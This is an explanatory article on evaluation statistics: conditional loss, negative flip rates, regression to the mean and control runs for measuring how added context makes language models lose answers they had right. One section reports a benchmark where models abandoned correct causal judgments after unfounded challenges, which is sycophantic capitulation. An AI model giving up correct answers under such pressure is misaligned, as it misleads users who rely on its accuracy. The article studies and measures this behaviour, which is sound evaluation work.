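# Measuring what a language model loses when context is added: scores on questions it previously answered correctly

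## Testing the same questions with and without added context

Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a language model can do. The model's accuracy is the share of those questions it answers correctly. A benchmark normally gives the model each question on its own, but in everyday use other text usually accompanies the question. A company that builds a product on a model places a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer usually never sees) before the customer's question. A search assistant adds passages from the web or a document store. Some products give the model a persona, and a long conversation includes all its earlier turns. This surrounding text is the context, and it can change a model's answer even when the correct answer doesn't depend on it.

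The simplest way to measure the change is to run the benchmark twice, first with the bare questions and then with the context added, and compare the two accuracies. However, the two accuracies don't show which answers changed. Because both runs use the same questions, a paired test can compare the model's two answers to each one. Some evaluations use this pairing to measure only losses, by adding context to the questions the model answered correctly on its own and counting how many it no longer answers correctly.

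### Four outcomes and one identity

The model answers each question without added context in the baseline condition, and with a persona, system prompt, passages or long input in the context condition. Each question then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model answers it correctly in each condition.

| | Right in the context condition | Wrong in the context condition |
|---|---|---|
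| **Right in the baseline condition** | right both times | lost |
| **Wrong in the baseline condition** | gained | wrong both times |

The questions in the top row make up the baseline-correct set. Four quantities describe what the context did:

- Conditional loss (L) is the share of the baseline-correct set that the model answers wrongly in the context condition.
- Retention is one minus the conditional loss.
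- Conditional gain (G) is the share of the baseline-wrong questions that the model answers correctly in the context condition.
- Net change is accuracy with the context minus accuracy without it.

A short derivation ties them together. Let A be the baseline accuracy. Of the share A that the model had right, it keeps a fraction 1 − L, which contributes A(1 − L) to the new accuracy. Of the share 1 − A that it had wrong, it picks up a fraction G, which contributes (1 − A)G. Nothing else can produce a correct answer in the second run, so

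accuracy with context = A(1 − L) + (1 − A)G.

Subtracting A from both sides gives the net change, (1 − A)G − AL, which is the gain rate minus the loss rate, each weighted by the share of questions it applies to.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model answers 700 of them correctly in the baseline condition. With the context added, it gets 70 of those 700 wrong and answers 70 of the other 300 correctly. Accuracy is 70% in both conditions, so reporting only accuracy would hide these 140 changes. The conditional loss is 70 out of 700, or 10%, and the conditional gain is 70 out of 300, or 23.3%.

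The two rates differ, although the counts are equal, because the model originally gave fewer wrong answers than correct ones. For accuracy to hold steady, G (the share of originally wrong answers that become correct) must be A/(1 − A) times L (the share of originally correct answers that become wrong), where A is the baseline accuracy. That ratio is 2.3 at a baseline of 70% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a context that corrected every error could offset the loss of only about 5% of the originally correct answers.

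Accuracy with and without added context gives the difference between the number of answers lost and gained, but only a range for each number. For example, a model that scores 70% on 1,000 questions in both conditions gets 300 wrong in the second run. It could have answered anywhere from none to all of those 300 correctly in the first run, so L, the share of previously correct answers that it lost, could be anywhere from 0 to 43%. If it scores 95% in both conditions, L can be at most about 5%. If it has the same score of 50% or less in both, L could be as high as 100%, because the model could have lost every correct answer and gained the same number on other questions.

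When context is added, a current model's average accuracy can hold steady or even rise while it gets worse at questions it used to answer correctly, because gains on other questions offset the losses. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of pseudo-words, which carried no information, in front of benchmark questions. Average accuracy mostly stayed about the same. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, it changed by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They asked each question 20 times in each condition, so they could also estimate how much the chance of a correct answer changed on each question. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the typical change, up or down, was 4.8 points after correcting for sampling noise, and the average fall on the worst-affected tenth of the questions was 15.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 2.3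 points overall but fell by 17.6 points on its worst-affected tenth.

### Answers before and after a challenge

The identity is easiest to see in a study that reports both conditional rates. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,147 short scenarios, each with a claim about cause and effect that the model has to judge. For 304 of them, Geng and colleagues recorded the model's first answer, challenged it, and recorded its next answer. Chang (2026) describes the challenge in a companion paper, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, as a message suggesting a mistake and asking the model to think again. The model received this message whether or not its first answer was right, so the added context is unfounded doubt. Geng and colleagues call the conditional loss the "Bad Flip Rate" and the conditional gain the "Good Flip Rate".

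The percentages they give, together with the total of 304, are enough to recover the underlying counts.

| Model | First accuracy | Lost (L) | Gained (G) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 34 of 267 (12.7%) | 24 of 37 (64.9%) | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 113 of 298 (37.9%) | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 221 of 294 (75.2%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 27.3% |
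| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 188 of 248 (75.8%) | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 39 of 188 (20.7%) | 116 of 116 (100%) | 87.2% |

Newer models have superseded all five, but their figures illustrate the arithmetic. Every row satisfies the identity. For instance, GPT-5.2 loses 34 of its 267 correct answers, keeps 233, and gains 24, for a total of 257 out of 304, or 84.5%. Its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, or ten questions, even though 58 answers, nearly one in five, changed between correct and incorrect.

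GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 25 points to the highest of the five, even though it lost a fifth of the answers it originally had right. It did better than GPT-5.2 on final accuracy and net change but had a higher conditional loss, so which of the two coped better with the challenge depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all ten of its errors but lost 221 correct answers. The identity predicts this problem for strong models, which have few errors to correct and so can gain little to offset their losses.

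The conditional gain in this table needs more cautious interpretation than the conditional loss. For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is based on six and ten questions, respectively. The scenarios also have only two possible verdicts, so a model that abandons a wrong verdict gets the right one unless it declines to commit. This may explain why GPT-3.5 corrected all its wrong answers better than any reconsideration of the evidence does. Still, GPT-3.5 kept 149 of its 188 correct answers, so it was not simply reversing its verdict after every objection.

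Claude Haiku 3.5 does not behave like a model that gives way under pressure, either. Such a model would abandon wrong answers as well as right ones, but Haiku corrected only 3 of its 56 wrong answers. Switching to "ambiguous" would produce this pattern if the scoring counted that answer as wrong in both cases, but the published rates can't show whether this happened. The fall in overall accuracy from 81.6% to 20.7% would not have revealed the pattern without separate rates for initially right and initially wrong answers.

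Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the table about context in general. The second answer comes in the same conversation as the first, so the model sees its earlier reply instead of starting fresh. Part of a conditional loss can also be luck, since a model that guessed correctly once may well guess wrongly the next time (regression to the mean).

### Losses as a share of what?

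Some evaluators divide the number of lost answers by the size of the baseline-correct set, which gives L, while others divide it by the total number of questions, which gives A × L. The second figure cannot exceed the baseline accuracy, because a model can lose only answers it originally got right. Suppose two models each lose 90 answers on a 1,000-question benchmark, the first starting with 900 correct answers and the second with 200. Both lose 9% as a share of all questions, but their conditional losses are 10% and 45%, and a user who relied on the second model's answers would be far worse off.

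Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores, which average over all questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, GPT-4.1's score on the typical question changes by only 1.0 point, but the model's baseline accuracy there is 3.8%, so it has very little room to fall.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing the two denominators on a different kind of model. The study tested models on questions about what the people in a story know, believe or intend. One of these models, Jev, selects an answer from a list and returns a probability for every option, but writes no text. In one experiment, Jev answered 2,958 questions with the answer options alone, and then again with a written reason attached to each option. In the aligned version, each answer came with a reason that a language model had written to support it. In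 the crossed version, the list paired every answer with every reason, so the correct answer also appeared with arguments for other answers.

Chung and colleagues call it a "repair" when a wrong answer becomes correct and "damage" when a correct answer becomes wrong. They report both as shares of all outcomes, weighting each source benchmark equally. Jev answered 88.1% of questions correctly without reasons and 11.9% incorrectly. Dividing damage by 88.1% gives the share of correct answers that were lost, and dividing repair by 11.9% gives the share of wrong answers that were corrected.

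| Version | Repair (all outcomes) | Damage (all outcomes) | Net change | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reasons | 6.96% | 3.27% | +3.69 points | 58.5% | 3.7% |
| Crossed reasons | 6.69% | 7.08% | −0.40 points | 56.2% | 8.0% |

In the crossed version, repair and damage appear about equal, and the net change is close to zero although 13.8% of the outcomes changed. The conditional rates show that Jev corrected more than half of its few errors and lost about one in twelve of its many correct answers. Both descriptions are accurate. With shares of all questions, repair minus damage equals the net change without weighting, and an operator can estimate what portion of traffic will change from correct to wrong. A user can use L to judge how likely a given correct answer is to be lost.

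The choice of denominator doesn't affect comparisons between conditions that share a baseline. For example, going from aligned to crossed reasons slightly more than doubles Jev's damage with either denominator. The choice matters when the baselines differ, as they do between two models, or when comparing losses with gains. Dividing by the baseline-correct set is a problem at very low accuracy, because the set becomes tiny. It also complicates comparisons between models, because no two have quite the same set, so their conditional losses refer to different questions.

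Some of Jev's losses in the crossed version may come from malformed output rather than from misleading reasons that changed its judgment. Chung and colleagues count an invalid output as an error. Across these questions and 1,803 older ones, 451 of Jev's 9,522 responses in the crossed version were invalid, nearly all because the probabilities did not add up to one. The crossed lists are also longer and more repetitive, which could lower scores by itself.

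### Where the measure came from

To count lost answers after adding context, researchers use a method that others developed to compare an old model with its replacement. In that comparison, the input stays the same and the model changes. The four outcomes and the arithmetic are the same in both settings.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, took the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct recommendations that the new model also gets right, which is the same as retention. In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs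 a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. By the limits worked out above, this update can have broken at most 2 in every 95 correct predictions. The conditional loss is tiny, but the doctor may still act on wrong advice because she no longer checks the predictions for elderly patients.

The same researchers tested this with people. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an automated assistant that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice. They could also work out the answer themselves, for no reward or penalty. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning when the assistant was wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%.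 Compared with teams whose assistant was never updated, these teams of a worker and an assistant did worse if the update introduced new errors and better if it didn't.

Better models also don't tend to keep the old correct answers automatically. When Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across three prediction tasks and two types of model. The lowest score was for a model predicting deaths in hospital, which improved clearly on the standard measure of discrimination but misclassified 60% of the cases that the earlier model had got right.

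The other earlier measure is the negative flip rate, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. A negative flip is an image that the old model labels correctly and the new one does not, and the rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all images. The researchers compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one copy with the other produces a negative flip rate of 5.2%, or a conditional loss of 6.6%, with no change in accuracy.

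Yan and colleagues saw that the negative flip rate was hard to compare across datasets because it can never exceed the new model's error rate. They therefore defined a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. In the notation used here, the old accuracy cancels, leaving L divided by the new error rate. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would fail at its ordinary error rate on questions the old model got right, and the relative rate would be 100%. For two separately trained copies of a smaller network, it was about 30%, meaning the second copy was about 30% as likely to fail on an image the first got right as on images overall.

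Later papers don't all define negative flip rate the same way. *ELODI* (2022), a method for reducing negative flips, still divides by all samples. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the samples the old model answered correctly, which gives the conditional loss. For GPT-3.5 in the table of challenged answers, the first definition gives 12.8% and the second 20.7%. Anyone comparing negative flip rates from two papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

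The share of correct judgments lost when a language model is updated can depend heavily on the direction of the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one judging method, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 loses 6.7% of the judgments Llama 3 got right, while switching back loses 21.8% of those Llama 3.1 got right. The judgments both models got right make up 93.3% of Llama 3's correct judgments and 78.2% of Llama 3.1's, so Llama 3.1 must have made about 19% more correct judgments. Switching back loses the judgments that the upgrade had gained.

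Similar tests replace the inputs instead of the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) sets answering aside and replaces the retriever, the component that selects which passages to fetch, then tracks each query before and after the change. An evaluation of added context goes further by comparing results with some added text and with none.

### When the losses matter more than the average

Net change is the right figure for someone who has never used a system before and asks it a single question. That person can't know how the system would have answered under other conditions, so every correct answer is worth the same to them. Adding the challenge as context raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 188 to 265, which is an improvement by that standard.

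Losing correct answers matters more once people have come to rely on them. The doctor in the readmission example had stopped checking one group of patients. Other software can rely on a model in a similar way, and Yan and colleagues point out that new errors can break the later stages of a system even when the average error has fallen. Zhang and colleagues warn that in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, a single lost answer may set off an action that nobody can reverse. Gains do little to compensate, because the person or program that would benefit from a newly correct answer usually already works around the old error and may go on doing so.

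To quantify this preference, suppose that losing a correct answer does w times as much harm as gaining one does good. The context is then worth adding only if (1 − A)G is greater than w × AL, meaning that the model gains more than w answers for each one it loses. In the 1,000-question example, the gains and losses are equal, so the context does more harm than good if w is above one. GPT-3.5 gained 116 answers and lost 39, so the challenge is worth adding if w is below about three. For Jev with aligned reasons, the limit is about two.

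*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that lets a finished model decline questions that have no answer. A model that declines too readily will also refuse questions it used to get right. The method therefore sets the threshold for declining by measuring, on held-out examples, how many of the original correct answers are lost. It keeps that loss within a limit before trying to catch more of the unanswerable questions.

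## Why correct answers are lost on a second run even when the context does nothing

A model can lose some of its correct answers just by answering the same questions again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a question on some runs and fail it on others. The questions it answered correctly on one run therefore include some that it got right by luck. It will typically miss some of these on the next run, and the evaluator will record a loss even if the added context did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for a good result to do worse when measured again.

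### The loss from an unchanged second run

Give each question a solve probability p, which is the chance that the model answers it correctly on one run. Suppose that nothing changes between two runs and that the luck on one run has no bearing on the other. A question enters the baseline-correct set with probability p. It enters the set and then fails on the second run with probability p(1 − p). Writing E[ ] for the average over all questions, the share of the set that the model loses on a large benchmark is

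repeat-run loss = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p].

The denominator is the baseline accuracy. Questions the model always or never solves add nothing to the numerator, and questions it solves half the time add the most.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions. The model always solves 600 of them, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the remaining 200. The table shows the expected counts for two runs under identical conditions.

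| Questions | Right on run 1 | Of these, wrong on run 2 | Wrong on run 1 | Of these, right on run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 always solved | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 solved half the time | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 never solved | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **Total** | **700** | **50 (7.1%)** | **300** | **50 (16.7%)** |

The model loses 7.1% of its correct answers, corrects 16.7% of its wrong ones, and scores 70% both times. Losses and gains balance for any mix of questions, because right-then-wrong and wrong-then-right are equally likely when p stays the same. Chance alone can therefore change many answers without changing accuracy. The earlier example, with 70 answers lost and 70 gained, suggests a smaller effect of context if 50 of each would have changed anyway.

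The size of this loss depends on both accuracy and how widely the solve probabilities vary across questions. It equals 1 − A − Var(p)/A, where A is the baseline accuracy and Var(p) is the variance of the solve probabilities. Suppose two models both score 70% on 1,000 questions. If one always solves the same 700 and never solves the other 300, its repeat-run loss is zero, while if the other solves each question 70% of the time, its repeat-run loss is 30%. An evaluator who compared them on conditional loss could report a large difference in how they handle context even though context had affected neither.

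### Requiring more than one correct run

One remedy is to include a question only if the model answers it correctly several times in a row. In the same example, each extra run halves the number of borderline questions (those the model solves half the time) that are included.

| Correct runs required | Questions admitted | Borderline questions among them | Loss on an unchanged next run |
|---|---|---|---|
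| 1 | 700 | 100 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 650 | 50 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 625 | 25 | 2.0% |
| 5 | about 606 | about 6 | 0.5% |

The rule lowers the loss by discarding the questions that cause it, and these may be the ones that context affects most. Suppose a persona cuts the model's chance of answering each borderline question correctly from 50% to 20% and doesn't affect the others. Accuracy falls by 6 points. Requiring three correct runs instead of one removes most of the noise, but also most of the persona's effect on the measured loss. If one correct run is required, the model loses 80 of 700 answers, or 11.4%, which is 4.3 points more than it would lose without the persona. If three are required, it loses 20 of 625, or 3.2%, which is only 1.2 points more.

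Taking a majority of three runs keeps more questions but doesn't help with those the model solves half the time. The model answers half of these correctly in at least two of the three runs, so 100 of the 200 borderline questions are still admitted and the next single run still loses 7.1%. The majority rule works better for questions with solve rates further from 50%. For a question solved 20% of the time, it lowers the chance of admission to about 10%.

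If the evaluator requires k correct runs, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p on each run passes with probability p^k. It passes and is then answered correctly on the next run with probability p^(k+1). If nothing changes before that run, the expected retention is therefore E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k], and the expected loss is one minus this ratio.

Real benchmarks don't divide neatly into three groups, and the strict rule looks less effective under a smoother assumption. The beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, has parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). If the solve probabilities follow it, those of the questions that pass k runs follow a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b. The retention is the mean of this new distribution, (a + k)/(a + b + k), and the loss is b/(a + b + k).

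With a = 0.219 and b = 0.094, the beta distribution gives the same 70% accuracy and the same 7.1% loss after one correct run as the three-group example. After three correct runs the loss is 2.8% instead of 2.0%, and after ten it is 0.9% instead of 0.02%. The difference comes from questions that the model solves perhaps 90% of the time, which it often answers correctly many times in a row before getting one wrong. An evaluator who has seen only a string of correct answers can't tell which pattern applies, and has to measure the remaining loss with a repeat run.

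### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know an answer can still pick it by chance, which is a special case of the same effect. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate the loss from luck without repeating any runs. They test models before and after further training, measure the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and subtract the share they would expect from guessing.

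The estimate of lucky answers assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the m options. On average, one guess is right for every m − 1 that are wrong, so if the model gets a share 1 − A of the questions wrong, it gets a share (1 − A)/(m − 1) right by luck. On a four-option test with 80% accuracy, the 20% of questions answered wrong imply that about 6.7% of all questions were answered correctly by luck.

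Harmon and colleagues then multiply the lucky share by the model's overall error rate after training:

chance loss = (1 − A before)/(m − 1) × (1 − A after).

The published formula assumes that an answer the model guessed correctly is no more likely to be lost on the second run than any other correct answer. But a model that didn't know the answer the first time usually still doesn't know it. It guesses again and fails with probability (m − 1)/m, which is three in four on a four-option test, however well it does on the other questions. If the model doesn't know the same answers on both runs, the chance loss is (1 − A before)/m, and the published formula subtracts too little.

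The formula subtracts too little, as an example with an unchanged model shows. Suppose the model knows the answers to 733 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 267. It guesses about 67 of those correctly, for a total score of 800. On a second run, it guesses again and gets 50 of those 67 wrong. The formula subtracts only 13, so the other 37 questions, or 3.7% of the test, still appear to have been forgotten.

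In general, for an unchanged model, the formula removes the right amount multiplied by the share of questions the model doesn't know. It is exact for a model that knows nothing, such as the pair of random two-option classifiers that Harmon and colleagues use to motivate it, but it misses a larger share of that amount as models improve. With four options, the total error can't exceed 4.7% of the test. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting of 10% to 20% moderate, so this error alone can't produce a moderate result, but it could raise a low one into that range.

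The corrected figure in the paper's worked example doesn't match either version of the calculation. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and the corrected figure is "only about 6%". The formula gives a chance loss of 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The version that assumes stable ignorance gives a chance loss of 5%, which leaves 5%. The paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 still has the figure from the 2025 preprint.

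The starting figure of 10% is also doubtful, because it is correct only if no wrong answer became right. A model that guessed again on the 20% of questions it first got wrong would get about a quarter of them right, or 5% of the test. For its accuracy to fall by ten points, it would then have to lose correct answers on 15% of the test.

An evaluator can arguably subtract less for lucky guesses when the model itself has changed. Training may teach the model some of the answers it previously guessed, so it gets those questions right again. When the evaluator adds only a persona or a system prompt, the model is the same in both conditions, so it is more natural to assume that it still doesn't know the answers it guessed, unless the added text contains them.

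Even then, the correction depends on how the model guesses. It may be able to rule out two of four options and so guess correctly half the time. If the 600/200/200 example were a four-option test, the published formula would subtract 30 lost answers and the version with stable ignorance would subtract 75, but the true number is 50. Neither formula can recover the true number from accuracy alone.

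Harmon and colleagues offer two safeguards, but neither shows how large the correction should be. They average their results over at least three runs, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves the bias in place, because each pairing of a run before training with one after it has the same expected loss from luck. They also compare their measure with a stricter one, which counts a question as forgotten only if the model got it right in two runs before training and wrong in two runs after. The two measures rise and fall together across the parts of their benchmarks, but they could do that even if one were consistently too high. In the 600/200/200 example, the stricter measure would still report 1.5% forgetting for an unchanged model.

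### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer. Every solve probability is then 0 or 1, and the repeat-run loss is zero.

Temperature 0 may not prevent these losses, because adding context changes the prompt. When two answers are almost equally likely, the model picks the same one each time it sees the same wording, but a few irrelevant words may be enough to make it pick the other. In the 600/200/200 example, the model might answer 100 of the borderline questions correctly at temperature 0 and repeat all 100 correct answers on an identical run. If an irrelevant sentence made half of those answers wrong, the model would still lose 50. For this kind of test, solve probability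 is more usefully defined as the chance of a correct answer across prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of variation. They gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. Each model attempted every task ten times at temperature 0 with identical prompts, then five times with each of four small changes to the prompt: removing extra spaces, putting labels around the request, adding a general instruction about tool use before the request, and adding that instruction after it. Each model's average accuracy stayed within about two points across the four versions.

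Chen and colleagues conclude that rewording creates 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That comparison is misleading because it divides the standard deviation for single tasks by the standard deviation for scores averaged over all 150 tasks, and averaging greatly reduces the second figure. Their appendix gives the rerun figures for single tasks, which allow a fair comparison. A task's result can only change by −1, 0 or 1, so when gains and losses nearly balance, squaring the standard deviation of these changes gives roughly the share of tasks whose result changed.

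| Model | Tasks that ever changed in ten identical runs | Results that differ between two identical runs | Results that differ between two wordings (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 (2.7%) | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this basis, rewording changed about 20 times as many results as rerunning for the small Llama model, three times as many for Gemini, and no more for the larger Llama model. The figure of 20 is uncertain because only one task's result ever changed when the small model repeated the test. But for two of the three models, an identical rerun would clearly understate how many answers an irrelevant edit can flip. These edits were also very small compared with a page of persona description or several retrieved passages.

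Hosted models don't always give the same answer to an identical prompt, even at temperature 0. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026), a study of how to choose the best model for each question, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions in August 2026. Both runs used the same service, temperature 0 and the same random seed. Of the 4,116 model-question pairs, 221 (5.4%) changed between right and wrong. The models lost 115 correct answers and gained 106, close to the even split expected from chance.

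Lee also gives enough detail to work out the repeat-run loss for some of the models.

| Model | Right on run 1 | Lost on run 2 | Gained on run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 248 | 16 (6.5%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 249 | 11 (4.4%) | 6 of 45 (13.3%) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 248 | 10 (4.0%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 249 | 4 (1.6%) | 7 of 45 (15.6%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 244 | 0 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

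All five models scored between 83% and 85% on the first run, but their repeat-run losses ranged from zero to 6.5%. If an evaluator had added a persona that had no effect before the second run, Claude Sonnet 5 would have looked about four times as fragile as Claude Opus 5. Because so few answers were lost, the order of the models could easily change on another pair of runs.

How often results change also depends on the type of question. Repeat runs changed 73 of the 588 coding results from Lee's 14 models (12.4%), but only one of the 588 mathematics results. The repeat-run loss measured on one benchmark therefore can't be used as an estimate of the loss on another.

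Grading can also add noise, because evaluators often use a second language model to judge answers that have no fixed wording, and this judge may change its verdict on the same text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the answers fixed and had four judges compare each one with a reference answer ten times at temperature 0. The chance that two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. It was 5.2% for Sonnet 4.5 on the first benchmark and about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on both. These may be underestimates, because Ayyagari did nothing to stop the service from returning stored replies.

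Gemini's verdicts follow a similar pattern to the 600/200/200 example. On the first benchmark, 87.5% of its verdicts never changed in ten runs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from coin tosses. The changes largely cancelled out in the overall results, and every model that Gemini judged stayed on the same side of the reference in all ten runs.

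This cancellation doesn't occur in conditional loss, which counts only changes from correct to incorrect. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers, then grades the same answers again and reverses 5% of all its verdicts, half in each direction. The evaluator would record a conditional loss of 3.6% even if the model had repeated every answer word for word.

### The same mistake in a rebuilt image test

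Regression to the mean has misled benchmark builders before. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs long used to test image classifiers. In 2019 a team built a new test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as it could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, which raised the worry that they didn't generalize well. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how the team had chosen the photographs.

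The team wanted the new photographs to be as easy to recognize as the old ones from ImageNet. For each photograph, it asked roughly ten online workers whether the label fitted, then matched new photographs to old ones by the share who agreed. Many labels in the pool of new photographs fitted poorly, while the ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality check. So when a new photograph and an ImageNet photograph had the same high share, the new one's was more likely to be due to chance in which workers were asked.

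Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time. The two sets then have identical records, so only more flips, such as another ten, would reveal the difference.

In the 2019 measurements, an average of 73% of workers accepted the label of a new photograph and 71% accepted that of an old one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the averages were 80.7% for the new photographs and 85.2% for the old. Both averages rose, probably because the researchers screened the workers more carefully, but the old photographs now had the higher one. Data from the 2019 team also suggest that noise in the matching caused the accuracy gap, since redoing the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten widened the gap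 from 12 to 14 points.

By these estimates, noisy selection accounts for between half and about 70% of the average drop of 11.7 points, depending on the method. Reweighting the new photographs by the fresh measurements cut the drop to 5.7 points, but even 40 workers give a noisy measurement. A standard correction for that remaining noise brought the drop down to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true agreement rates brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

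*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers a competing explanation for part of the gap. Many photographs show several objects, but the test accepts only one label. The paper cites an earlier estimate that this applies to 34.4% of the new photographs and 30.0% of the old. When Anzaku and colleagues gave 315 classifiers credit for the other valid labels, the gap shrank substantially. The two explanations may overlap, since workers might hesitate over a label when a photograph shows several things. Anzaku and colleagues don't dispute that the matching was biased, but their result makes it harder to say how many of the lost points the bias caused.

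More measurements reduce this kind of bias slowly, as they do with repeated correct runs. Engstrom and colleagues analyzed a simplified case where the agreement rates follow beta distributions. With n workers per photograph, a share n/(n + a + b) of the new test set has the intended distribution. The rest, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, still looks like the unfiltered pool.

### Choosing questions that a model failed

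Selection has the opposite effect when only the questions a model got wrong are kept. Some benchmark builders do this to make a test that current models find hard. The models they used for screening start with a score of zero on the finished test, but some of their failures were bad luck. On an unchanged second run, their expected score is E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p], the conditional gain of a repeat run, which is 16.7% in the 600/200/200 example.

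Lee's results show how large this effect can be for current models. On the second run, Claude Opus 5 would have scored 15.6% on a benchmark made from the 45 questions it failed on the first. Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored 26.1% on one made from its own 46 failures. Someone who didn't know how the questions were chosen could mistake either score for progress.

Developers have the same problem when they collect a model's failures, write a new system prompt to fix them, and test it only on those questions. A prompt with no effect would have appeared to fix a quarter of Sonnet's errors, and the test would have missed the 16 correct answers that Sonnet lost between the same two runs. Keeping only questions that the model has failed several times helps, but it has the same limits as requiring several correct runs. In the 600/200/200 example, 225 questions remain after three failures, and the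 model still solves 5.6% of them on its next attempt.

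## Control runs that separate the context's effect from chance

A conditional loss alone doesn't show how many answers the model lost because of the context and how many it would have lost anyway. To separate the two, the evaluator needs at least one more run, a control that keeps as much of the context condition as possible but leaves out the part under test. The evaluator then subtracts the loss in the control run from the loss with the context. The meaning of the difference depends on what the control run keeps.

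### Subtracting a repeat run

The simplest control is to repeat the questions without the context. The evaluator selects the questions the model answers correctly in a baseline run, then asks each one twice more, once alone and once with the context. The excess loss is the share answered wrong with the context (the conditional loss) minus the share answered wrong alone (the repeat-run loss).

To see what this estimates, let p be a question's solve probability without the context and q its solve probability with it. The question enters the baseline-correct set with probability p and then fails in the context condition with probability 1 − q, so

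conditional loss = E[p(1 − q)] / E[p].

The repeat-run loss has the same form, with p in place of q. Subtracting it leaves

excess loss = E[p(p − q)] / E[p].

The term p − q is how much the context lowers the model's probability of solving a question. Excess loss is the average of these drops, weighted by p, so questions the model usually solves count most. A question it always solves has twice the weight of one it solves half the time, and a question it never solves has zero weight.

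In the 600/200/200 example, suppose the context lowers the model's chance on each borderline question from 50% to 30% and doesn't affect the others.

| Questions | Right on the selecting run | Of these, wrong on a repeat run | Of these, wrong with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 always solved | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 solved half the time | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| 200 never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **700** | **50 (7.1%)** | **70 (10.0%)** |

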